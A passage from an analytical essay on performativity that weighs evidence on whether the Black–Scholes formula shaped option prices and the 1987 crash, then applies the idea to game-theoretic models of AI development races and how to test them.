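The McDonald's result is less secure than its t-statistic suggests. It covers only one share, and a popular one. The prices before the exchange opened come from calls that dealers advertised in newspapers, while the later ones come from the exchange, so the data source changed on the date of the break. Advertised prices include the dealer's profit, so some of the 15-point drop could be the difference between dealer and exchange prices, although the exchange itself removed part of that difference. The average of 1.2 points covers more than 17 years, so it can't show how quickly the gap closed. The bear market of the mid-1970s also raised realised volatility sharply, which would have narrowed the gap for a while even if traders hadn't changed how they priced options.

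Some firms, including Gladstein's, had the formula's values on the exchange's opening day. If such firms began selling at once, the performativity account would also predict a break at the opening. If only a handful of traders used the formula in the first months, a sudden drop points to the exchange as the cause. We can't tell from Mixon's price series how many traders used it then.

Even so, he has the better case on the level of prices. His evidence is much weaker on the flatness of implied volatility across strike prices, where the argument about spreading applies. Brokers in the 1870s offered only one put and one call on each share at a time, so he had to estimate implied volatility at other strike prices. He finds a skew that was first negative, then positive, then negative again, but he has no measurements of its size just before and just after 1973. The exchange may well have lowered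 implied volatility overall, while users of the formula flattened it across strike prices.

### Could any formula have done the same?

If traders made prices fit Black–Scholes by using it, they might have made prices fit some other formula by using that instead. MacKenzie's example of an algebra mistake that doubles the value of every call helps show which forces would correct a wrong formula, and when they would fail.

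The three-month call with a strike price of $100, worth $6.58 in the earlier example, costs $13.16 under the mistaken formula. A seller who hedges with shares can expect a profit of about $6.58 per call, so users of the formula who buy at that price keep losing money to people who don't use it.

Once puts are available, the mistake can be exploited without any theory of volatility. The correct value of the put with the same strike price is $5.34, and the mistaken formula doubles it to $10.68. An arbitrageur sells the call for $13.16, buys the put for $10.68 and buys a share for $100, at a net cost of $97.52. In three months he will have exactly $100, whatever happens to the share, because either he or the holder of the call will exercise an option at that price. A certain $100 in three months is worth $98.76 today, so he makes $1.24 without risk. (The Chicago exchange listed only calls until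 1977, so in its first years the correction would have had to come from hedged selling.)

Rubinstein's test would also have revealed the mistake. Doubling the prices of the $100 and $110 calls gives them implied volatilities of about 63 and 45 per cent, far from a flat line. Healy concludes from such examples that a wrong formula would have failed because its users lost money, even if traders had used it in the same way as the right one and what they did had matched what researchers measured just as closely. The feedback between trading and testing therefore can't fully explain the formula's success, because the formula also had to be good enough to trade on.

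But the correction only works if people who disagree with the price can sell. In the 1870s small speculators couldn't, and Mixon's fitted price for an option was $6.20, nearly double the $3.50 it was worth at the share's actual volatility. On his more cautious estimate, the price was still about 50 per cent above that worth. Some of the excess was probably fair payment for risk, as the sample includes many railway shares and spans a financial crisis. Still, an error close to the one MacKenzie says could not have lasted did last for years in a market with few sellers. MacKenzie's argument is right about an exchange where anyone with capital can sell, so it relies on the same institution that his rivals credit.

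We can also infer little from it about small errors, because arbitrageurs have no reason to correct a discrepancy that costs more to exploit than it yields. Within that margin, prices could have stayed in line with any of several slightly different formulas if most traders had adopted it. Use of Black–Scholes is most likely to have mattered within this margin, which for an option worth $5 was probably a matter of cents for market makers and rather more for everyone else.

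### Doubts about whether the formula did anything

Brisset (2017) argues in *On Performativity* that the Black–Scholes model "never became a self-fulfilling model". He takes the crash of October 1987 as empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model.

He is right about the theory's account of share prices. The model assumes that they never jump, and pricing options by a formula doesn't stop shares from jumping. But the convergence test compares the formula with option prices, which did come close to it in 1976–78 and in 1986. The 1987 crash doesn't change that. It can show that the earlier fit depended on traders ignoring a danger that was there all along, which is a good reason to call the performative effect temporary, but not to deny it.

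Espen Haug and Nassim Taleb, who had both worked as option traders, raise a different objection in *Option Traders Use (Very) Sophisticated Heuristics, Never the Black–Scholes–Merton Formula* (2011). They argue that traders had long priced and hedged options by rules of thumb and by the arbitrage relation between puts and calls, and that they kept doing so after 1973. On this view, academics justified what traders already knew how to do.

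Mixon found some support for this in old books and magazines. A journalist in 1846 described buying a call and selling half as many shares, which is close to the hedge that Black–Scholes gives for an option with a strike price near the share price. In 1902 the writer Higgins calculated the typical monthly fluctuation of various shares, added a cushion for interest, default and profit, and proposed setting strike prices that far from the market price. He admitted that traders didn't generally use such methods and set their strike prices much closer to the market price.

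Haug and Taleb's claim that traders "never" used the formula is too strong for the 1970s, when floor traders paid for sheets of Black–Scholes values. It is much more plausible for the period after 1987. A trader who enters a different volatility for each strike price has dropped the model's central claim and is using the formula to quote prices. MacKenzie himself notes that banks and hedge funds now rarely trade options directly from the original model, though its method of matching an option with a constantly adjusted portfolio is still fundamental. The number of traders who "use the formula" could therefore have stayed high while the practice that flattened the line of implied volatility across strike prices disappeared. Anyone dating exposure to the model would have to record how traders used it as well as whether they did.

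MacKenzie's remark about theory as an "empty gloss" draws on Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah's criticism of the US spectrum auctions. Applied to Chicago, their criticism would mean that traders consulted the sheets and then dealt at whatever price the crowd in the pit had reached. The objection is serious for the theory's role in winning respectability, since an exchange seeking approval will quote any economist who supports its case. It is less convincing for spreading, because a trader who sells one option and buys another on the basis of a number on a sheet has placed orders he would not otherwise have placed. Interviews with former traders are not a good way to find out whether there were enough of those orders to move the market.

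Muellerleile (2013), in *Turning Financial Markets Inside Out*, argues that Chicago's urban economy played a key role in creating financial derivatives, and complains that studies of performativity tend to treat markets apart from their place and politics. The options exchange grew out of the Board of Trade, whose members had traded grain futures in pits for generations. MacKenzie and Millo accept much of this. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* they describe exchanges as moral communities that can get their members to make sacrifices for a common project, which self-interest alone would not easily do.

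The presence of Chicago's traders explains why there was an exchange with market makers willing to take risks for small gains, but not why options with different strike prices came to imply the same volatility. Somebody had to compare the options in a consistent way, and the formula was the obvious tool. A local rule of thumb could have worked if it gave similar answers, but nobody in this debate has produced one that fits the 1976–78 prices as well.

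### Portfolio insurance and the crash

The use of option theory may also have contributed to the formula's loss of fit after 1987, because one application, portfolio insurance, may have helped to cause that year's crash. Portfolio insurance is a technique for keeping a fund's value above a chosen floor. A fund could get this protection by buying a put on the whole index, but portfolio insurers instead imitated such a put by moving money between shares and cash according to the theory behind Black–Scholes.

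According to the theory, a fund that wants the index's gains and a floor of K at time T should hold S × N(d₁) in shares and K × e^(−rT) × N(−d₂) in cash, where S is now the index level and the other symbols have the same meanings as before. If the index is at 100, the interest rate is 5 per cent and volatility is 18 per cent, a fund that wants a floor of $95 in six months needs $74.64 in shares and $27.43 in cash. The total is $102.07, of which $2.07 is the cost of the protection.

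As the index falls, the formula requires the fund to hold less of it:

| Index level | Units of the index to hold |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 95 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.43 |
| 80 | 0.14 |

A fall of 5 per cent means selling about a fifth of the shares, and a fall of 20 per cent means selling about four-fifths. In practice, managers usually sold index futures, which was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

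This works if the index falls gradually and the fund can sell on the way down. The fund would then be worth about $93.30 when the index reaches 80, enough to reach the $95 floor with interest and its few remaining shares. If the index drops from 100 to 80 before the fund can trade, the fund is worth only $87.14. Moving everything into cash then would leave it with about $89 after six months, well short of the floor.

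One fund can follow these instructions without affecting anyone else, but when many funds do so, their selling lowers the index, and the formula then requires them to sell more. The model assumes that its users can trade without moving the price and that prices don't jump. Widespread portfolio insurance can make both assumptions less true.

The presidential commission that investigated the crash, chaired by Nicholas Brady, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The market fell by about 10 per cent in the three days before Monday 19 October. The commission estimated that the insurers' models required sales of at least $12 billion in response, and that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion by the weekend. They started Monday with a large backlog of shares to sell, and other traders knew it.

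On that Monday, index futures fell much further than the index itself. Heavy selling of futures by insurers would produce such a gap, but so would delays in the share market, because an index calculated from the last recorded trades lags when many shares have stopped trading.

Foreign markets provide a rough comparison group. Richard Roll, in *The International Crash of October 1987* (1988), compared 23 national markets and found that all of them fell that month. The US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency, although portfolio insurance was much more common in the United States than elsewhere. This is strong evidence that a market could fall severely even if few of its investors used portfolio insurance. It is not quite decisive, because a fall in New York can frighten investors in Sydney or London, so portfolio insurance in the United States may have affected other markets too.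 MacKenzie concludes that it seems impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash.

The later mispricing counts as counterperformativity only if use of the theory caused the crash or made it considerably worse, and if the crash caused the lasting change in option prices. Most people in this debate accept the second condition but disagree about the first.

The competing explanation is that traders learned that crashes happen. Share prices had always been able to jump, so puts with low strike prices had been too cheap all along, and the new skew corrected the mistake. The formula would then have lost its fit because traders understood the risk of crashes better, even if no one had ever used it to insure a portfolio. The skew's persistence somewhat supports this explanation. If traders had feared only the selling programmes of 1987, the skew should have shrunk as those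 programmes declined. It didn't, though traders may have expected some other group of investors to be forced to sell next time.

Mixon's older data complicate the learning account. His sample includes the financial crisis of September 1873, when share prices plummeted together, yet the skew changed direction over those two and a half years instead of settling on the side that a fear of crashes would suggest, so a crash evidently doesn't always leave a lasting skew. The quotations stop less than two years after the crisis, and conditions particular to individual shares influenced them heavily, so they can't show why 1987 was different. Perhaps large investors had begun to buy protection through options. Mixon cites research finding that the balance of buying and selling significantly affects the skew, and he suggests that the arrival of index options in 1983 may have changed that balance.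 He also reports that the skew on single shares, which had varied in sign during the 1970s and 1980s, was firmly negative by the 1990s, which makes the change harder to treat as peculiar to index options.

In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford distinguish three mechanisms of counterperformativity. One is hedging that disturbs the market in the underlying asset, as in portfolio insurance. Users of the formula buy or sell shares according to it, and their trades change how the shares behave.

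Another mechanism is gaming, which doesn't require anyone to move a price. When an institution uses a model to govern people, they learn what scores well and adapt. Suppose a rating agency uses past default rates to judge bundles of loans. Banks will look for loans that score better than they deserve and fill the bundles with them, so people's reliance on the ratings makes them less accurate.

MacKenzie and Bamford call the remaining mechanism deliberate counterperformativity, in which someone uses a model to create a world radically unlike the one it describes. For instance, a speculator might use option theory to calculate the prices at which other people's hedging programmes will have to sell, and then trade to trigger those sales. Portfolio insurers in 1987, by contrast, wanted the market to stay as orderly as the model assumed, and they lost money because it didn't.

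### The comparisons that are missing

The Chicago case shows that using a model can affect the quantity by which researchers judge it. Traders used Black–Scholes to find differences in implied volatility, and trading on those differences reduces them. This probably brought prices somewhat closer to the model, though the early price tests can't show by how much.

Better records of who used Black's price sheets would have helped a great deal. A dated list of his subscribers could have shown whether prices moved closer to the formula's sooner for the options those traders dealt in. That comparison could still mislead, because traders may have bought sheets for the busiest options, whose prices were likely to move closer to the formula's anyway.

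The exchange expanded slowly, which makes it possible to separate its effect from the formula's. It began with options on 16 shares, while New York dealers continued to sell options on others. If implied volatility fell towards realised volatility for both groups at the same time, the spread of the formula would be a good explanation. If it fell only for the listed shares, and then for each further share as the exchange added it, the exchange would be the main explanation. Mixon's study of McDonald's covers only one listed share and doesn't compare it with unlisted ones.

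## Step one: derive predictions from race models that could turn out false

Researchers could test Black–Scholes because it rules out different implied volatilities for two options on the same share with the same expiry date. The usual summary of a race model, that rivals hurry, rules out almost nothing. A company without rivals would also hurry if chips became cheaper or its owners were impatient. Two companies might speed up together because the same investors had put money into both. Patent-race models in economics and Lewis Richardson's arms-race equations also have rivals respond to each other. If developers speed up after a race model spreads, all of these explanations fit.

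A better prediction specifies which developers hurry and what would make them slow down, and it should differ from the prediction of at least one competing theory.

### How safe the leader can afford to be

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

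A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the lead, which is the best team's capability minus the second team's. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

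s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it goes up to that limit and no further:

leader's safety = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.3. It would overtake, because winning would earn it about 0.3 and staying behind only 0.25. When the leader's safety is 0.4, the second team earns 0.2 whether it overtakes or stays behind. In equilibrium the second team's own safety is 0.2, which keeps it so close that the leader can't choose a higher safety without being overtaken. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8, while doubling the enmity to 1 instead would lower it to 0.2.

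*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same equation to a pledge by AI developers to donate part of any enormous profits. The pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the firms pledge half their profits and value donating the money as much as keeping it, their effective enmity halves. In the example, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8 although its lead hasn't changed.

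Nobody can observe enmity directly, and the same is true of volatility in option pricing. With a lead of 0.2, any safety level from 0.2 to 1 fits the model at some enmity. As with volatility, an analyst can calculate the implied enmity, Δ/s, and check whether it stays constant when the lead between the same two rivals changes. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stays the same, safety should rise from 0.4 to 0.6. If safety stays at 0.4, implied enmity has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, so either relations have worsened or the model is wrong.

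A lead of 0.2 is one that a rival could cancel by giving up a fifth of full safety. This unit is awkward because real leads are measured in months or benchmark scores. We can check for proportionality without knowing the conversion rate between the real measure and the model's unit, but that rate has to be constant.

### What teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues found that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are almost level both cut their precautions.

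The ranking partly depends on enmity. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1, the risk is zero under complete ignorance, 56 per cent under private knowledge and 42 per cent under public knowledge, so public knowledge is now safer than private. Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout, but it is rare among real developers, who know at least something about their own work.

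Adding teams raises the risk if they have either full information or none. With full information, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because the best two of five teams are usually closer together than two teams alone. For any given lead, the leader's safety is the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), however many other teams are running. A new developer that enters far behind should therefore have no effect on the leader, contrary to the view that more competition always means more haste.

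Extra teams can even reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### Adding luck, imitation and time

In the original model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker of two states win by luck. The paper defines decisiveness as how much a lead in score improves a state's odds of winning. Its results match the original model's when luck plays no part. As luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting safety, so it usually cuts less.

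Luck also affects how dangerous information is. In the simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1 in score gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

They infer that states should be more careful early on, when nobody knows which research will work. For example, they note that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939–40, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. Secrecy and haste came as the estimates narrowed. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war during that later period, which would have produced secrecy and haste anyway.

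Another of their cases shows why a tester has to decide in advance whether to treat capabilities as public or private information. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. If capabilities are public, the model predicts that a state so far behind will be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues reasonably treat the case as one of private information, because the Americans were guessing. In that version, a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. But if researchers choose the version after seeing what happened, the case can't count as a test.

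*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that players work out their best move. Players in its simulated population instead tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move. Unsafe players develop v times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains.

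In a short race the final prize matters far more than income along the way. If the prize is worth 1 per unit of time at safe speed, two safe players get 1/2 each and two unsafe players get (1 − p)v/2 each. They all do better playing safe if p > 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)v, and leaves the safe player with nothing. Safe play tends to spread only if it does better against an even mix of both types:

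1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)v + (1 − p)v/2, which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between these thresholds, players would be better off if everyone played safe, but the population drifts towards unsafe play. Extra teams widen this range. In a long race, steady income matters more than the prize, and safe play spreads more easily.

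These players only imitate, so none of them needs to know the model. If real developers behave this way, those that have never heard of race models should act much like those that have. Han and colleagues do suggest that talk of a race, and of how soon it will end, could change how it unfolds, but they leave that for later work.

### Two models from 2026

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed continuously, from 0 to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that ends both firms' profits. A firm that keeps level with safety knowledge is pacing, and one that always develops at top speed is racing.

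Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind goes at top speed until it catches up. The leader waits, unless it is already so far beyond safety that it prefers to continue. Seeing the lagging firm go at top speed is therefore no evidence that the two firms are in a racing equilibrium, and the leader's behaviour is more informative.

They also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a rival can see a new system only after its release, and safety advances at half of top speed. A firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the rival can respond soon enough.

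This paper and the one by Armstrong and colleagues concern different kinds of information, which may be why their results seem to contradict each other. Teams in the older model learn how strong their rivals are before making a one-time choice, while firms in the newer model learn what their rivals are doing in time to respond. Anyone who tests whether transparency slows a race has to specify which kind of information they mean.

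*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models any number of identical labs, each of which chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. The labs share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. In the main example, the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazard rate summed over the whole race) is about 1.39, which means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A lab with two rivals will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule for all labs, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

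In this example, racing labs use half their computing power for research. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so it is not a prediction. The model does predict how labs respond to changes. If one lab cuts its research almost to zero, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. If all labs have to raise their safety share from 5 to 10 per cent, they also raise research from 50 to 59 per cent, leaving less computing power for customers. A fourth lab would push research up to its maximum of 95 per cent, assuming that an extra lab leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged at a given research share. If each new lab brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as labs are added.

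All five models predict more caution when people think a disaster would be more likely or worse, so that prediction alone can't distinguish between them. They differ in whether caution increases gradually or suddenly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. A leader that comes to think disaster is twice as bad therefore has half the enmity, and its safety rises smoothly with each such revision. In the models with thresholds, small revisions may have no effect until one crosses a threshold and caution rises sharply.

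| Model | Leader | Laggard | New information | Higher perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | More careful as its lead grows | Less careful than the leader, but more careful the further behind it is (if enmity is below 1) | Knowing nothing is safest | Gradually more safety |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same if luck plays no part, and usually safer if it does | The same if luck plays no part | Public knowledge is safer than private unless small leads decide the race | Gradually more safety |
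| Han and colleagues | No prediction, since nobody starts ahead | No prediction, though some players copy an unsafe rival | Catching unsafe players discourages them, mainly in long races | A switch to safe play above a threshold |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Waits or races, depending on risk and on what it expects | Top speed until it catches up | Seeing a rival's work sooner makes pacing easier at intermediate risk | A switch from racing to pacing at thresholds |
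| Gan | No prediction, since labs are identical | No prediction | Immediate publication of all findings slows every lab | Less research, if delay makes AI safer |
| Main disagreement | A long lead allows caution, or gives the leader more to lose by waiting | A distant laggard relaxes, or goes at top speed | Openness adds danger, or supports restraint | Gradual or sudden change |

### When a race model could make itself true

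Fudenberg and Koh's model has three regions of risk, and belief in a race could matter much more in one of them than in the others. A firm's profit grows by α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by β for each unit of its rival's. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. This makes its profit grow faster by (1 − g)α if its rival's speed stays the same, or by (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival also switches from pacing to racing. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety.

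- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth outweighs the danger even when both firms race. Racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

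In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm earns 0.40 per unit of its initial profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A leader that slows down until a racing rival catches up, and then resumes racing, earns 0.340. The leader would prefer that both pace, but it races if it expects its rival to race.

In this middle region, the same firms with the same technology and payoffs can end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects of the other. If a race model led both firms to expect a race, it could therefore bring one about, which would be Barnesian performativity. A widely shared expectation of restraint could likewise bring about restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI firms to slow frontier development, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. If the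 firms are in the middle region, statements like these could matter even without any penalty for breaking them.

When the hazard is low, firms race regardless of what they have read, so the race model fits from the start and its fit can't improve much. When the hazard is high, expecting a rival to race shouldn't be enough to keep firms racing constantly, because a leader with that expectation still does better by slowing down.

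This argument has limits. The firms may have settled into one equilibrium long before anyone published a model. If they can hide their work until release, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of risk, but only under a looser definition of equilibrium that allows threats firms might not carry out. A leader that starts far beyond safety may also keep racing even where pacing is an equilibrium.

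A model can also change what people believe about the payoffs. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a race and warns that it may end in disaster. One reader may speed up after concluding that rivals will cut corners, while another may slow down after concluding that disaster is more likely than they had thought. The paper would then have a Barnesian effect on the first reader and a counterperformative effect on the second, so researchers studying its influence would have to find out what each reader took from it.

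States may face similar regions. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing, and the outcome depends heavily on how much harm they think a loss of control would do. Both race if they think it would do little harm, and both pause if they think it would do very great harm. In between, there can be a "Trust" world, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, or a "Subversion" world, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. A change in expectations about the rival could tip the Trust world either way, but it shouldn't change the outcome in the Subversion world.

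### Do the incentives form a race at all?

Researchers disagree about which of these situations is real. Many people who argue for racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Their critics often describe a stag hunt, also known as a coordination game or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. A race model could cause a race in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma the race would happen anyway.

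*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes two defenders of the racing view. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any safety treaty would be very unstable, because a government worried enough to want one would also see that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but according to those who fear superintelligence, building it is the same as firing it, and the losing side has no chance to retaliate.

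The essay replies with a simple model. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, W the value of winning safely and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe. If neither side builds, both get 0. Building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so it is better than holding back only if q is below W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning safely is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the other side.

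This answers the claim that a race is inevitable, but Aschenbrenner and Ash still have a point that restraint would be fragile. Suppose that W is 1, D is 9 and q is 20 per cent, which makes the game a stag hunt. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should race if it thinks its rival is more than 56 per cent likely to race. If losing is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. Fear of losing therefore makes a smaller suspicion enough to start a race, even though it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. It also gives race models more influence, because they can create that suspicion.

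In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND research institute, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. In their model, the country that first develops AI of roughly human-level generality gets A, the other gets B, and both lose c if either accelerates. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does has a chance x of coming first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game if it is less than c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 per cent, accelerating alone brings an expected gain of 2 before subtracting c, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the countries value the shared loss at less than 2.

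Katja Grace, an AI researcher, questions whether rushing to build AI is even in a developer's own interest. In a 2023 essay for Time, she points out that an AI race, unlike an ordinary arms race, may be won by the AI itself. Whether rushing benefits a developer depends partly on how much safer a slower pace would be, how bad it is to come second and how much danger each extra racer adds. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she distinguishes behaviour from incentives, because developers may be going fast, and say that they are racing, even if going fast is bad for them. Observing haste therefore doesn't prove that a race model has the right payoffs.

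Of the facts on Grace's list, the models seem to disagree most about how much danger an extra racer adds. The RAND report assumes that one accelerating country causes as much danger as two. Holding back therefore adds no safety once a rival accelerates, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium. The 2026 essay makes the same assumption, but its author adds in a reply to readers that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, mutual pausing might become the only equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader reduces the danger by slowing down, so it will slow down alone when the risk is high enough.

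Others reach different conclusions from similar starting points. Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a race would then risk war between great powers and loss of control, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and arrives at mutual sabotage. Sabotage leaves different evidence from corner-cutting, so a test could distinguish Root's model from the others. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the contest with China is a race.

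### Predictions specific enough to test

A convergence test could use any of these predictions, and laboratory experiments can impose some of the conditions directly.

- When a leader's advantage over the same rival grows and relations between them don't change, its safety effort rises in proportion, up to full safety. If safety effort stays flat or falls, Armstrong and colleagues' full-information model is wrong.
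- A new developer that enters far behind leaves the leader's safety effort unchanged, while one that enters almost level with the leader reduces it. This also follows from the full-information model.
- When two rivals learn that they are further apart than they thought, the one behind becomes more careful, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when luck plays little part and enmity is below its maximum. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it goes at top speed until it catches up.
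- At intermediate risk, labs hold back more often if they can see each other's unreleased systems sooner. Fudenberg and Koh's model would be in trouble if earlier disclosure regularly led to faster development.
- When outside pressure makes every lab spend more on safety, labs also put a larger share of their computing power into capability research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, offers a chance to check this, because it requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race.
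- At intermediate risk, developers change speed when their expectations of a rival change, even if risks and rewards stay the same. At low or high risk they don't. If exposure to a race model had the same effect at every level of risk, it would probably be working through something other than the choice between two equilibria.

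## Step two: establish who used a race model, and from when

A before-and-after test needs the date when a developer adopted the model, and the wrong date can badly distort the result. In the earlier example, a model predicts that 10 per cent of budgets will go to safety. Suppose one developer's share drops from 16 to 12 per cent when it adopts the model at the start of 2021. A tester who knows that date finds a fall of 4 points. A tester who dates adoption to the start of 2024, and uses 2018–23 as the period before, averages three years at 16 per cent with three at 12 and finds a fall of only 2 points. If the share had instead drifted down by a point a year for unrelated reasons, from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2026, a tester would find convergence whichever date in between they chose.

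In the Chicago options case, we know when the formula was published, and Black's price sheets are physical evidence that people used it. The evidence for AI is less clear. *Racing to the Precipice* appeared in a journal in 2016. By that autumn, at least one US senator was already warning about losing to China, and over the next decade race models, talk of a race and competition all grew together. A company that sped up in 2023 could have been responding to any of these, or to how popular chatbots had become.

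Much of the talk about AI races also does not come from formal models. Its images come from the Cold War, such as the arms race and the "Sputnik moment", and it usually leaves out the distinctive claim of a race model, that haste reduces safety. The belief that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the world is a claim about the prize, and plenty of people believed the same about other technologies without any model of AI development.

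### Three grades of exposure

An actor's exposure to race models can be sorted into three grades, each of which needs different evidence. An actor at the first grade has only heard race language. An actor at the second reasons with a race model, working out its own best choice from what it expects a rival to do. An actor at the third has written the model's logic into a rule or procedure for staff to follow when a rival moves.

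Speeches, hearings and news articles show who has heard race language, but they are weak evidence of what anyone will do, because the same language can support very different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes members of Congress citing the race with China to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, cited it to argue for tighter limits on chip exports and against the Trump administration's policy. Blake Moore, a Republican, complained in January 2026 that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it.

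Evidence of reasoning is an argument whose conclusion would change if the rival's conduct changed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made such an argument to the US Senate in 2018, when he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones that faced different rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists this among many examples of companies using the race argument to resist regulation or win contracts, so it is hard to know how much the argument guided anyone's decisions. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,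 is AI that can do most mental work as well as people). One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Private papers written before a decision would be much better evidence than these public statements. So would a case in which the reasoning led an actor to do something it would rather have avoided. Interviews fall in between. Biden administration officials told reporters in private that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, but they said so in January 2025, as they were leaving office.

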